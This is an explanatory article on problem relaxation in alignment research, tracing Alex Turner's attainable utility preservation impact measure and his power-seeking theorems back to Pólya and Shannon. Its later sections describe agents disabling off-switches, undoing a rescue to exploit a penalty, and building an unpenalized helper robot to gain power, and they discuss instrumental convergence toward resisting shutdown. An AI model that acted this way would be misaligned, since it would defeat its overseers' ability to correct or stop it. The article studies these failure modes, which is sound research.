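# Problem relaxation as a tactic in alignment research

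## What it means to relax a problem

Problem relaxation is a way of working on a problem that is too hard to solve all at once. The solver drops or weakens some of the constraints, solves the easier version, and then uses that solution to work on the original problem. Mathematicians and programmers have long worked this way. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want, *Problem relaxation as a tactic* (Turner, 2020) recommended the method to people new to research. Alex Turner, then a graduate student, published it on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers post and debate.

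Turner imagines a newcomer who gives up on alignment after listing everything a safe superintelligent agent would have to satisfy. The goal used in training has to capture what people want ("outer alignment"), and the trained system has to actually adopt that goal ("inner alignment"). The agent must keep up with rivals built without such care, must not take much longer to train, and its designers must know all of this ahead of time. Predicting what people want might help, but that requires modeling people, which brings its own problems. The agent might also modify itself, and it has to reason about a universe that contains it.

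Most of the constraints on the list seem to Turner plausibly necessary and worthwhile, but he thinks nobody should start with all of them, because nobody can solve a problem with that many conditions in one go. (He admits in a footnote that he has not surveyed any newcomers and that his portrait of them is a guess.) He recommends starting with the simplest instance of the problem that still confuses you and making many simplifying assumptions, but warns, "don't assume away all of the difficulty". The next step is to solve what is left.

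These steps don't include a procedure for putting the constraints back. In the comments, one reader partly filled this gap by describing a key skill in AI safety as moving back and forth between "could we solve this if we assumed Y?" and "can we assume Y?".

Turner also says the tactic works badly on problems that are not well posed, such as free will. A commenter tried it on free will, proposing a model in which one part of the mind generates ideas at random and another part, mostly deterministic, picks among them. A second commenter replied that combining two things a person cannot control does not produce something the person can control. Neither could point to a condition that an answer must meet, so there was no definite condition to drop and then restore.

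### Pólya's square

The advice has roots much older than alignment research. *How to Solve It*, the mathematician George Pólya's 1945 guide for teachers and students, is built around a list of questions to ask when stuck. One item reads, "Keep only a part of the condition, drop the other part". The next two questions are how far the remaining condition determines the unknown and how the unknown can vary.

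Pólya's example is the problem of drawing a square inside a given triangle, with two corners on the base and one on each of the other two sides. He gives no measurements, but numbers make the example easier to follow. Let the triangle have corners (0,0), (6,0) and (2,4). The left side then lies on the line y = 2x and the right side on the line x + y = 6.

All four corners of the square have to land in the right places at once, but the problem becomes easy if we drop the requirement on the upper right corner. From any point (t, 0) on the base near the left end, a vertical segment meets the left side at (t, 2t). This segment has length 2t, so it can be the left edge of a square whose lower right corner is at (3t, 0) and whose free upper right corner is at (3t, 2t). With t = 0.5, the square has side 1 and its free corner is at (1.5, 1). With t = 1, the side is 2 and the free corner is at (3,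 2), still inside the triangle. With t = 1.5, the side is 3 and the free corner is at (4.5, 3), outside the triangle beyond its right side.

The easier problem has infinitely many solutions, and their free corners all lie on the line y = 2x/3. The original problem also requires the free corner to lie on the triangle's right side, x + y = 6. Substituting (3t, 2t) for the corner gives 3t + 2t = 6, so t = 1.2. The free corner is therefore at (3.6, 2.4), and the square has side 2.4.

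How the dropped condition is restored matters. If someone had taken a single easy solution, say the square of side 2, and pulled its right edge out to the triangle's side, they would have met the dropped condition but ended up with a rectangle 3 wide and 2 high instead of a square. The answer came from asking how all the easy solutions vary and picking the one that also meets the dropped condition, which is why Pólya's two follow-up questions matter.

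### What carries over and what does not

Relaxing a problem only removes requirements, so every solution to the original problem also solves the relaxed one. John Wentworth (2020) concludes, in a comment under his post *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, that the relaxed problem can never be harder than the original, and that if it seems harder, somebody has made a mistake.

The same inclusion gives a test for impossibility, because if R is empty, S is empty too. Wentworth's *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory* gives the example of a holiday with a budget of $1,000 and flights that cost $800. The relaxed problem ignores hotels. If the cheapest flight had cost $1,100, the traveller would have known that the trip was over budget without looking at any hotels.

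A solution to the relaxed problem may not solve the original. The square of side 2, for example, solves the three-corner problem but not the four-corner one. Sometimes the relaxed problem has solutions and the original has none, as when we look for a number whose square is 2 and the original problem requires a whole number. Pólya warns that passing to a wider condition lets in "improper, adventitious solutions" that have nothing to do with the problem, and he considers any one-way reduction riskier than replacing a problem with an equivalent one. The time spent on the side problem may also be wasted.

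A relaxed problem "cannot be harder" than the original in the sense that any solution to the original also solves the relaxed version. A person may still not find the relaxed version easier to think about. Pólya uses the term "inventor's paradox" for cases where the more ambitious of two problems is the more accessible. A solver can therefore be better off attempting the more ambitious problem.

Turner's phrase "simplifying assumptions" covers several different moves. One is to drop a constraint, as with the fourth corner. Another is to grant a resource that no real solver has, such as unlimited computing power or a perfect model of the world. This is also a relaxation, as long as the solver doesn't have to use the resource. Wentworth stresses that assuming unlimited computing power allows a solution to use an ideal but computationally infeasible method of prediction, but does not require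 it to. Requiring it would add a constraint, so S might no longer lie inside R, and the simplified problem could have difficulties that the real one lacks.

A special case keeps every demand but applies it to a narrower range of things. Pólya's example is the diagonal of a rectangular box with edges a, b and c. Setting c = 0 flattens the box into a rectangle, whose diagonal is √(a² + b²) by Pythagoras. Applying Pythagoras again, to that diagonal and the third edge, gives √(a² + b² + c²) for the box. Using a special case differs from dropping a constraint in how the solver returns to the original problem, even though one could describe "it must work for every other c as well" as the dropped demand. Dropping a constraint leaves the solver with too many candidates to filter, while a special case gives the solver a pattern that must be shown to continue. Turner used each method in one of his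 own two projects. He developed his impact measure, which penalises an AI for changing too much, by granting himself resources, and his theorems about power-seeking by studying small special cases.

In *Relaxation-Based Search*, Wentworth suggests ignoring "slack" constraints, which a planner can easily satisfy later, and keeping "taut" ones, which use up most of the freedom in a plan. A person booking a flight home for the holidays can ignore how to reach the airport, because a train, a taxi or a car will all do. If they ignored the flight instead and turned up at the airport on December 22nd, they probably wouldn't get a seat. In an unfamiliar field nobody knows in advance which constraints are taut, and Wentworth suggests finding out by looking at how crude ideas fail. Suppose the task is to put an object into orbit without a big rocket. A weather balloon or a very tall tower could get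 it to the edge of space or beyond, but it would fall back down, because staying up takes an enormous sideways speed. These failures show that speed is the taut constraint and height is a slack one.

### Solving the problem with unlimited computing power

Turner credits the idea to earlier work, and one example he had in mind at the whiteboard was computer chess. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) describes a procedure that plays perfectly. It lists every legal move from the current position, then every reply, then every reply to that, until each line of play ends. Every line must end because a rule declares a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The procedure marks each ending as a win, a draw or a loss, then works backwards, assuming each player always picks their best move. This gives the value of the current position and the right move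 to play.

No machine could run the perfect procedure. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves, and that a game has about 40 such pairs, which makes 10^120 lines of play. At one line per microsecond, he calculated, the first move would take more than 10^90 years. (The division actually gives about 10^106.) He then turned to programs that a real computer could run. They search only a few moves ahead and rate the positions they reach with a rough score instead of a known win, draw or loss. The score counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or a knight and 1 for a pawn, with adjustments for things like weak pawns and mobility.

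Shannon's feasible program keeps the backward reasoning of the impossible one, in which the machine maximises its score and expects the opponent to minimise it. The two programs differ in how deep they search and how they evaluate the position at the end of each line. In Pólya's terms, the relaxation was useful because Shannon could reuse the method of the easier problem, rather than its result.

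Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a research policy from this history in his essay on the methodology of unbounded analysis, which Turner quotes and cites as a forerunner. Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment research group. He calls a procedure that would work given unlimited computing power an "unbounded solution". Much work may remain after finding one. Programmers needed several new basic insights and 47 years to get from Shannon's paper to the victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Lacking an unbounded solution is worse. Yudkowsky's example is Edgar Allan Poe, who wrongly argued in 1836 that no arrangement of gears could play chess, because no move in chess follows necessarily from the one before. Poe had noticed exactly the feature that makes chess take so much computation, but he did not have the idea of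 searching a tree of moves, and without it more gears would not have helped him.

The impossibility test also applies to what people know. Anyone who knew a workable solution would also know one that works with unlimited computing power. So if nobody can state a program that would solve the problem even with unlimited computing power, nobody has a workable solution either, and Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that people are confused about what the work consists of. His other main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which searches all plans with unlimited computing power. Because Hutter had specified AIXI completely, critics could point out that it would try to seize control of its own reward signal, and nobody could reply that they had meant something else.

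Chess fits awkwardly with Wentworth's advice to drop slack constraints and keep taut ones, because Shannon dropped the limit on computing power, which was about as taut a constraint as chess had. Wentworth's advice suits a traveller, who already knows what a finished trip looks like and wants a plan that will still work once the details are filled in. Dropping a taut constraint would waste the traveller's effort. Poe, however, did not know what playing chess amounted to as a computation, and for someone in that position even a program that needs too much computing power to run is progress.

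Yudkowsky is also more specific than Turner about what keeping part of the difficulty involves. For example, one could study how an agent can safely build a successor that shares its goals by assuming that the agent simulates the successor's actions exactly before approving or refusing it. This assumption removes the problem being studied, because an agent that can simulate its successor exactly must be larger than the successor, and the aim was to understand agents that build successors at least as capable as themselves. He suggests that one warning sign is a paper that was too easy to write. His remedy is to state what the simplification removed and add it as a new requirement. In this example, the agent must be able to approve a successor without knowing its exact actions. A simplification can also fail by representing the confusing part with a symbol, such as a term for "all other effects",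 without saying how to compute it.

### Whether people can learn the tactic

Alan Schoenfeld tested whether advice of this kind changes what people do in a small controlled experiment, reported in *Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance* (1979). Seven science and mathematics students at Berkeley took a test of five problems, had five training sessions over two weeks, and took a second test. All seven worked on the same 20 practice problems for the same time and saw the same solutions. Only four, chosen at random, also received a list of five named strategies and notes on each solution showing where a strategy was used.

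The four taught students completely solved 2, 0, 2 and 0 problems on the first test and 5, 2, 4 and 2 on the second. The other three went from 2, 1 and 2 to 2, 2 and 1. The taught students gained a little over two problems on average, while the others' average did not change. Each taught student gained more than any of the other three, which would happen by chance one time in 35.

One of the five strategies was to try a similar problem with fewer variables, and it is the closest of them to Turner's tactic. A problem on the second test asked for a proof that, for positive numbers p, q, r and s,

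(p² + 1)(q² + 1)(r² + 1)(s² + 1) / (pqrs) ≥ 16.

With a single variable, the claim is (x² + 1)/x ≥ 2, which holds because (x − 1)² is never negative. Multiplying four copies of this inequality together completes the proof. Three of the four students who had been taught the strategy found this proof. None of the other students finished, although one came close after working out the strategy herself from the practice problems.

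The study had only seven students, and the groups differed in more than whether the strategies were named. The taught students practised one strategy per session, while the others got the problems in mixed order. The taught students were also reminded every five minutes during the second test to look at their list. Schoenfeld did not test dropping a condition as such. The most useful observation may be that one taught student, who had the list in front of her and knew how to use the fewer-variables strategy, still spent her first five minutes on heavy algebra until the reminder came. Turner likewise reports that he tends to be too slow to relax research problems, though all his favourite ideas came from doing so.

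Schoenfeld returned to Pólya in a 1992 survey, *Learning to think mathematically*. Studies up to the 1970s had found little evidence that teaching such strategies helped, and in some of them students failed to apply what they had learned to new kinds of problem. Schoenfeld reports that later evidence favoured Pólya, but calls Pólya's descriptions "descriptive rather than prescriptive" because they let a reader recognise a strategy in use without giving enough detail to carry it out. "Examine special cases", for example, covers several different strategies. For a formula that depends on a whole number n, it means trying n = 1, 2, 3 and looking for a pattern. For a question about the roots of polynomials, that approach can be fruitless, and it helps more to try polynomials that factor easily. For a sequence built up from its first two terms, it means starting from 0 and 1. Schoenfeld thought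 one could find a dozen more such strategies, and that students can learn them when they are described at this level of detail.

Turner's instruction to "make simplifying assumptions" is about as general as Pólya's and open to the same criticism, because it does not tell a researcher which assumptions to make. Turner seems to have expected a criticism like this, since he spends most of the post describing how he found his own two results, reasoning that readers would forget the bare advice in five minutes.

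### Terms from reinforcement learning

Both results use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system, called the agent, learns from numerical rewards. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, which leads to a next state, possibly with some randomness. If the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, the model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. A reward function gives the agent a number for each state (in some versions, for each action). A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

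"Most" has to cover the future, and the usual convention is that later rewards count for less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The optimal value of a state is the discounted total that an agent starting there can expect if it acts as well as possible from then on. It satisfies

V(s) = R(s) + γ · max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where R(s) is the reward in state s and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads from s to s′. In words, a state is worth its own reward plus the discounted worth of wherever the best action leads. Shannon's backward reasoning has the same shape, with an opponent added.

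Suppose a robot stands in a corridor that earns it nothing. One door leads to a workshop, where it earns 1 point per step for as long as it stays. The other leads to a storeroom, where it earns 3 points once, and then to an empty room that earns it nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the workshop is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 on arrival, or 9 from the corridor, one step earlier. The storeroom is worth 2.7 from the corridor, so the optimal policy is to enter the workshop, and the corridor's optimal value is 9. With γ = 0.5, the workshop is worth 1 from the corridor and the storeroom 1.5, so the optimal policy is to enter the storeroom.

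Optimal value measures what the agent could achieve, regardless of what it then does. Turner calls this attainable utility when the reward function represents a particular goal. With γ back at 0.9, locking the workshop while the robot is still in the corridor lowers the optimal value of its position from 9 to 2.7, even though the robot has not moved or lost any points.

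## How dropping constraints led to an impact measure

In the spring of 2018, Turner was preparing to spend the summer on impact measures at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. An impact measure is meant to quantify how much an agent's action changes things, so that designers can penalise large changes. Designers can't list everything they don't want. Someone writing a reward function for a factory robot will remember to reward finished widgets but may forget to forbid spilling the paint or breaking the conveyor belt. A general penalty on side effects would cover these omissions.

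Turner had just posted an argument that no such penalty could be defined cleanly, which he retells in *Problem relaxation as a tactic*. Even if we had a function that listed every side effect of an agent's actions, we would still have to decide which effects to penalize the agent for. If we penalize it for all of them, including vases that people break, it has a reason to stop people from breaking vases. Turner calls such an agent "clingy". If we penalize it only for effects that are its own fault, it has a reason to get people to break vases for it, for instance by blackmail, in ways that don't technically count as its fault.

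### Finding out what impact is

That summer Turner went to his university library, determined to find either a clean solution or the exact reason why there was none. At the whiteboard, he realised that he didn't know what "impact" was, and he stared at the board for an hour. Then, with Shannon's chess procedure and Hutter's AIXI in mind, he began to assume he had extra resources.

Neither unlimited computing power nor a perfect model of the world helped. The blame argument suggests why, since its dilemma remained even with a complete list of side effects and a model of how people act. Better predictions would give the agent more information about what would happen, but not about which changes mattered.

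The third assumption was a fully specified utility function for human preferences, meaning a rule that scores outcomes by how much people value them. Given this function, Turner found it almost obvious what negative impact is. He first thought it was a fall in human utility, then corrected this to a fall in attainable utility for human values, meaning people's *ability* to achieve utility.

Turner used this assumption to define a quantity, and the definition still made sense once he dropped the assumption. The assumption seems to remove the whole difficulty because, as he pointed out in 2018, an agent that knew human preferences perfectly and acted on them would need no impact penalty.

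Once Turner stopped assuming access to the human utility function, which nobody can write down, he needed a substitute. He chose to penalise changes in attainable utility for many different goals, because damage to one goal usually damages others. Spilled paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine hinders the production of every kind of widget it could make. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will therefore probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has told it which one that is.

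Turner made a second substitution. He had defined the quantity by what *people* could achieve, but the penalty uses what the *agent* could achieve. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, he agreed that convenience was a large part of the reason, because designers know which actions a robot can take, while a person's options are hard to quantify. He added that there is a limit to how much people can lose if they can still correct the robot and it can still do the right thing.

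In his triangle problem, Pólya restored the dropped condition unchanged and got the required square. Turner used two substitutes for the constraints he had dropped, so the result was not guaranteed to solve the original problem.

The published story is also tidier than what happened. Turner admits in a footnote that he "whitewashed" his reasoning for the reader's convenience. The equation confused him at first, and he needed a few weeks to get a grip on why it seemed to work and a month or two to begin to understand it. He may therefore have had the formula before the clear reasoning that now leads up to it, which makes the episode weaker evidence that relaxing a problem produces discoveries. His first post on the idea, *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), does support part of the story. It quotes Yudkowsky's essay on unbounded analysis, and it derives its definition by starting from "bad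 impact" as a decrease in our ability to achieve our goals and then removing the word "bad".

### The formula

The 2018 version was itself an unbounded solution, because its penalty covered every utility function that a computer program could calculate. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced that infinite collection with a short list. They called the method attainable utility preservation, or AUP, and defined it for a Markov decision process in which the agent always has the option of doing nothing:

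PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action under consideration and ∅ is doing nothing. R is the primary reward function, which describes the task as the designers specified it. The designers also supply auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on. Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted total of reward Rᵢ that the agent could collect if it took action a now and then acted optimally for Rᵢ. The penalty uses absolute values, so gains and losses in ability both count. SCALE(s) is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the fraction expresses the change relative to what the agent could achieve after doing nothing. The parameter λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the penalty. The agent has to estimate how well it could achieve the auxiliary goals, but it never has to pursue them.

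*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) uses a simpler version that divides the penalty by the number of auxiliary goals instead of by SCALE. For example, suppose a vase stands between a robot and its destination, there are two auxiliary goals, and λ = 1. Smashing through the vase earns 2 points but changes one auxiliary value by 6 and the other by 0, an average of 3, so the total is 2 − 3 = −1. Walking round the vase is slower and earns 1.5. It changes the auxiliary values by 0.3 and 0.1, an average of 0.2, so the total is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. Doing nothing scores 0, so the robot walks round.

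If λ is below about 0.18, the robot smashes the vase. If λ is above 7.5, the penalty for even walking round the vase exceeds the reward, so the robot stands still. Designers can therefore start with a high λ and lower it until the robot does something useful, which is safer than starting low.

AUP avoids the blame argument by comparing each action with doing nothing, without assigning fault. If a person is about to break a vase anyway, the vase breaks whether or not the agent acts, so AUP doesn't penalize the agent for staying out of it. If the agent pushes someone into breaking a vase that would otherwise have survived, the agent's own ability to achieve vase-related goals changes, and AUP penalizes it for that change.

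The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, though this can seem odd because nobody minds a robot becoming more capable of doing the right thing. An agent that is about to be switched off can achieve almost nothing, so disabling the off-switch greatly *increases* what it can achieve. A penalty on losses alone would not penalize the agent for doing so.

### From small grids to the Game of Life

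Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, which are small grids where an agent moves one square at a time. The agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square in four of them and for rescuing a vase in the fifth. They also recorded a 2-point penalty, hidden from the agent, if it caused a particular side effect. By default, the agent had 30 auxiliary reward functions, each of which gave every state a random number between 0 and 1.

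The learning version of AUP learned its auxiliary values by trial and error over 6,000 episodes. A planning version used those learned values and had a perfect model of the gridworld, which let it plan nine steps ahead. The researchers compared both with an ordinary reinforcement learner and with relative reachability, an earlier method by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach.

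| Gridworld | Side effect to avoid | Ordinary learner | Relative reachability | AUP, learning | AUP, planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bumping into a pacing person | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
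| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

In the crate world, five random goals were enough to penalise the right thing. This is surprisingly few, given that random goals contain no information about crates or people.

The off-switch result depended on a perfect model, which Turner had assumed at the whiteboard. The learning version compared acting with doing nothing for a single step, but the shutdown came two steps into the episode. After one idle step the agent could still disable the switch, so disabling it immediately seemed to change very little. The planning version compared disabling the switch and then waiting with waiting from the start, and used the model to predict that the agent would keep running only if it disabled the switch. The learning version left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. At that setting it never finished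 a level in any of the gridworlds, because finishing ends the episode, wipes out every auxiliary value and incurs a penalty of λ, which is more than the 1 point of reward.

The vase on the conveyor belt shows why the exact comparison matters. Suppose the agent compares the present with a world in which it had never acted. In that world the vase fell off the belt and broke, so the agent is penalized for as long as the rescued vase stays whole. An AUP agent built this way collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing *from now on* removes that incentive but creates another problem, which Filan raised in the AXRP interview using an example from Krakovna's work. A robot opens a door on its way out, and wind will blow in and break a vase unless the robot closes the door. Because the vase would break if the robot did nothing, closing the door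 counts as a change and is penalized. Turner had no clean way to remove the first incentive without creating this problem.

SafeLife, the test suite in the 2020 paper, has billions of states and randomly generated levels, whereas the gridworlds had dozens of states, fixed layouts and no randomness. Its levels follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns reward for tasks such as creating grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. Green cells don't affect the reward, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed the green patterns.

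Learning how well the agent could pursue a random goal defined over whole screens would have taken far too much data, so Turner and colleagues let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each observation into a single number. They used that number as the only auxiliary reward, without choosing what it measured. The agent spent the next million steps learning how high it could push the number, and the last 3.9 million learning its assigned task under the AUP penalty, with λ rising from 0.001 to 0.1.

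The researchers compared AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone. On the easiest cell-building task, AUP caused 28% as many side effects as PPO and earned more reward. With randomly appearing yellow cells added, it caused 39% as many side effects and earned 11% more reward. AUP reduced side effects less on the other two tasks, causing about three quarters as many as PPO when the job was to clear red cells and 63% as many on a building task with more green cells, where it also earned less reward than PPO. A cruder penalty, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from the start, caused fewer side effects than AUP in both of those tasks but earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent with the cruder penalty usually earned nothing.

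These are good results for a method with no built-in information about green cells, but they are uneven. In a second experiment on the easiest task with the same settings, AUP's side effects were just over half of PPO's, compared with 28% in the first. The two experiments used different sets of random levels, and the paper's data suggest that AUP is sensitive to the choice of levels. In the main comparison, the agents also played the levels they had trained on. When the researchers gave the agent more levels, up to a new one every episode, side effects tended to rise, although even the worst AUP setting beat PPO.

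In SafeLife, one auxiliary goal worked well, but four or eight worked poorly. This conflicted with the original reasoning that preserving an agent's ability to achieve many goals protects the right one, so adding auxiliary goals should help, as it had in the gridworlds. The researchers suspected that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together. That would explain why one goal was enough, but they couldn't explain why more were worse.

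### Recent work that builds on AUP

Researchers still use parts of the method. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions, so the penalty no longer requires an estimate of how well the agent could pursue each auxiliary goal. It also adjusts λ while the system runs, whereas AUP fixes it in advance. This addresses a practical weakness of AUP, because the agent's behavior depends heavily on λ in both the vase example and SafeLife, where the agent stopped moving altogether when λ was too high. The paper also proves limits on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run.

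*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) has an agent imagine the results of an action and compare them with the results of doing nothing at that step, as AUP does. It penalises only negative changes. That suits an agent meant to avoid breaking things, but when Turner and colleagues tried a losses-only version of AUP in 2019, the agent disabled the off-switch.

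*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises a more basic objection, which is that AUP protects the agent's own options. The paper instead proposes a safeguard for the futures of whoever an AI is supposed to care for. Protecting the agent's own options is the second of Turner's two substitutions, and the best-known loophole in AUP exploits it.

### The constraints that never came back

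Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, found the loophole by imagining a robot in a long corridor. The robot earns reward for pressing a blue button at the far end. Certain squares nearby give whoever steps on them the permanent power to teleport anywhere, which represents becoming very powerful. The only auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting. Suppose this goal is worth 100 and the discount factor is 0.9. When the robot is two moves from a teleporting square, it could reach the red button in three turns, so its attainable utility is 100 × 0.9³, or about 73. When it is one move closer, its attainable utility is 81. The change of 8 far outweighs the reward for the blue button, so the robot stays away from the squares, as its designers intended.

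If the robot builds a second robot without moving any closer to a teleporting square, its own ability to reach the red button stays the same, so it incurs no penalty. It also incurs none if it then does nothing forever. The second robot, which is not penalized, walks to the nearest teleporting square and teleports to the blue button, producing the concentration of power the designers wanted to prevent.

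Turner tried to repair the formula by using the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal and penalising the agent for becoming better at it. Armstrong responded with a case where the first robot builds a second one that behaves differently depending on when it is completed. If the second robot is finished on time, it holds the first back for one turn before getting to work. If it is finished a turn late, it starts work immediately. Continuing to build and pausing for a turn then lead to the same expected reward, so the penalty does not distinguish between them. Armstrong's general point was that attainable utility is defined by what an agent "could" achieve, which the agent can change if it is able to restrict its own future actions. Turner basically agreed.

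The loophole does not refute the answer to the relaxed problem. If people had a measure of their *own* ability to get what they value, a powerful second robot that took that ability away would count as a large negative impact. The formula misses this impact because it measures the first robot's abilities instead. This substitute works reasonably well in a gridworld, where the agent cannot build anything, but fails once the agent is capable enough to separate its own abilities from its effects on everyone else.

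Turner had other doubts about highly capable agents. He told Filan that even a perfect impact measure would have a setting for how much impact to allow, and that competing firms would be tempted to turn it up until one went too far. The method also doesn't address inner alignment, because it changes only the training goal. The auxiliary goals also need to be about the right kinds of things. Filan pointed out that random goals about the positions of individual air molecules wouldn't help protect what people care about. Turner suggested writing the goals in the same terms as the main task, which brings back a little of the human judgement that random goals had seemed to make unnecessary.

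In 2022, looking back on his doctorate, Turner called AUP "pointless for AGI alignment" and thought he should have stopped working on impact measures much earlier. He was still pleased that preserving a single learned goal had produced cautious behaviour in complicated environments.

Turner valued the research mainly for what Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. His defence of it had never depended on installing AUP in a powerful AI, and two years earlier he had written that he was not very excited about restraining advanced systems this way. The relaxation did well as deconfusion. Turner could not say what impact was when he started at the whiteboard, and theAUP work gave him a definition precise enough for Armstrong to find exactly where its implementation failed.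 Hutter's complete specification of AIXI had similarly let critics find its flaw.

When he wrote the gridworld paper, he had only an intuitive idea of why protecting random goals should protect anything people care about. His intuition was that a dead agent can't achieve any goal, and a faster one can achieve most goals better. He then set out to find a formal explanation in very small Markov decision processes.

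## Power-seeking in small models and the return to realistic agents

In the spring of 2019, Turner was planning an illustrated explanation of AUP because his first post about it had confused people. He was trying to work out how an agent's ability to achieve one goal affects its ability to achieve unrelated ones. For example, someone who spends a lot of money on red dice gets closer to owning a great dice collection and further from becoming the world's best juggler. Much of AUP's success depended on connections like this.

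They are closely related to instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on or gathering resources. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had argued for it informally. It matters a great deal to people who worry about advanced AI because, if almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist shutdown, designers can't remove the danger by avoiding a few bad goals. Turner recalls in *Problem relaxation as a tactic* that he was unwilling to accept instrumental convergence as a brute fact and asked himself why it happens.

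He made progress when he stopped thinking about environments in general and drew one small one on a whiteboard. It seemed obvious to him, though he didn't know why, that most agents in it would go from state 1 to state 3. After half an hour he remembered a paper his advisor had assigned him, which described reinforcement learning in terms of the futures open to an agent instead of its policies. He then proved everything he could about small Markov decision processes without randomness, in which the agent sees the whole state and acts optimally. Half a year later he could explain much, but not all, of instrumental convergence.

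### A model with three endings

In a very small example, an agent chooses between two states, A and B. A is a dead end where the agent stays forever. From B, it must move to C or D, where it then stays forever. Each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The agent is patient, meaning it cares only about its long-run average reward, so only the state where it ends up matters.

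A, C and D are equally likely to have the highest reward. The agent should therefore go to B in two thirds of cases, even though the rewards don't favour any state. An agent in A can expect a reward of 1/2, while one in B can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two such random numbers.

The result depends on how patient the agent is. With a discount factor of γ, and values rescaled so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1, going to A is worth a and going to B is worth (1 − γ)b + γ · max(c, d), where lowercase letters denote the states' rewards. Since a is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that going to B is worth more equals the expected value of going to B, which is 1/2 + γ/6. For γ = 0.9, B is the better choice with probability 0.65. As γ approaches 0, the agent looks only one step ahead and this probability approaches 1/2.

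Even here, it helps to count futures instead of policies. There are four policies, because a policy has to specify what the agent would do in B even if it never goes there. Two lead to A and two to B, so counting policies doesn't show that B is special. But there are only three futures, and two of them go through B.

Turner described each future by its discounted number of visits to each state. With γ = 0.9, the future that ends in A has 1 visit to the start and 9 to A. The future that ends in C has 1 visit to the start, 0.9 to B and 8.1 to C. To get a future's value, we multiply each state's visits by its reward and add the results. The visits depend only on the environment, so Turner could study what an environment allows before choosing any rewards.

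### What "power" and "most" mean

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared at a machine learning conference in 2021, define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the optimal value of the state, R(s) is the state's reward, and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward whatever it does next. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. In the small model, A has a power of 1/2 and B has a power of 2/3, for every γ. Moving from B to C lowers the agent's power to 1/2, because it has no choice left.

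The definition of an optimal agent does not imply that it seeks power. Turner and colleagues built an environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second action is optimal two thirds of the time, so seeking power there is suboptimal for most reward functions.

Power also depends on which reward functions go into the average. If they all pay out only in A, then A has the most power. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on this choice, so they compared each reward function with its own rearrangements. Suppose the three endings have the values 3, 2 and 1 in some order:

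| A | C | D | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | B |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | B |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | B |

B is the better move in four arrangements and A in two. The same kind of count works for any values. If A is strictly best in an arrangement, swapping the values of A and C gives C the top value, which makes B the better move. Different arrangements stay different after the swap, so each one that favours A has its own partner that favours B. Whatever the values, then, at least as many arrangements favour B as favour A, which is what "most reward functions" means in the paper.

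The main theorem extends this to any finite Markov decision process with the right symmetry, including ones with randomness. It compares two sets of long-run behaviours that a patient agent could settle into. Suppose we can swap state labels so that the smaller set becomes part of the larger one, and that the agent's other worthwhile options share no states with either set. Then for most reward functions, the larger set is at least as likely to contain the best behaviour.

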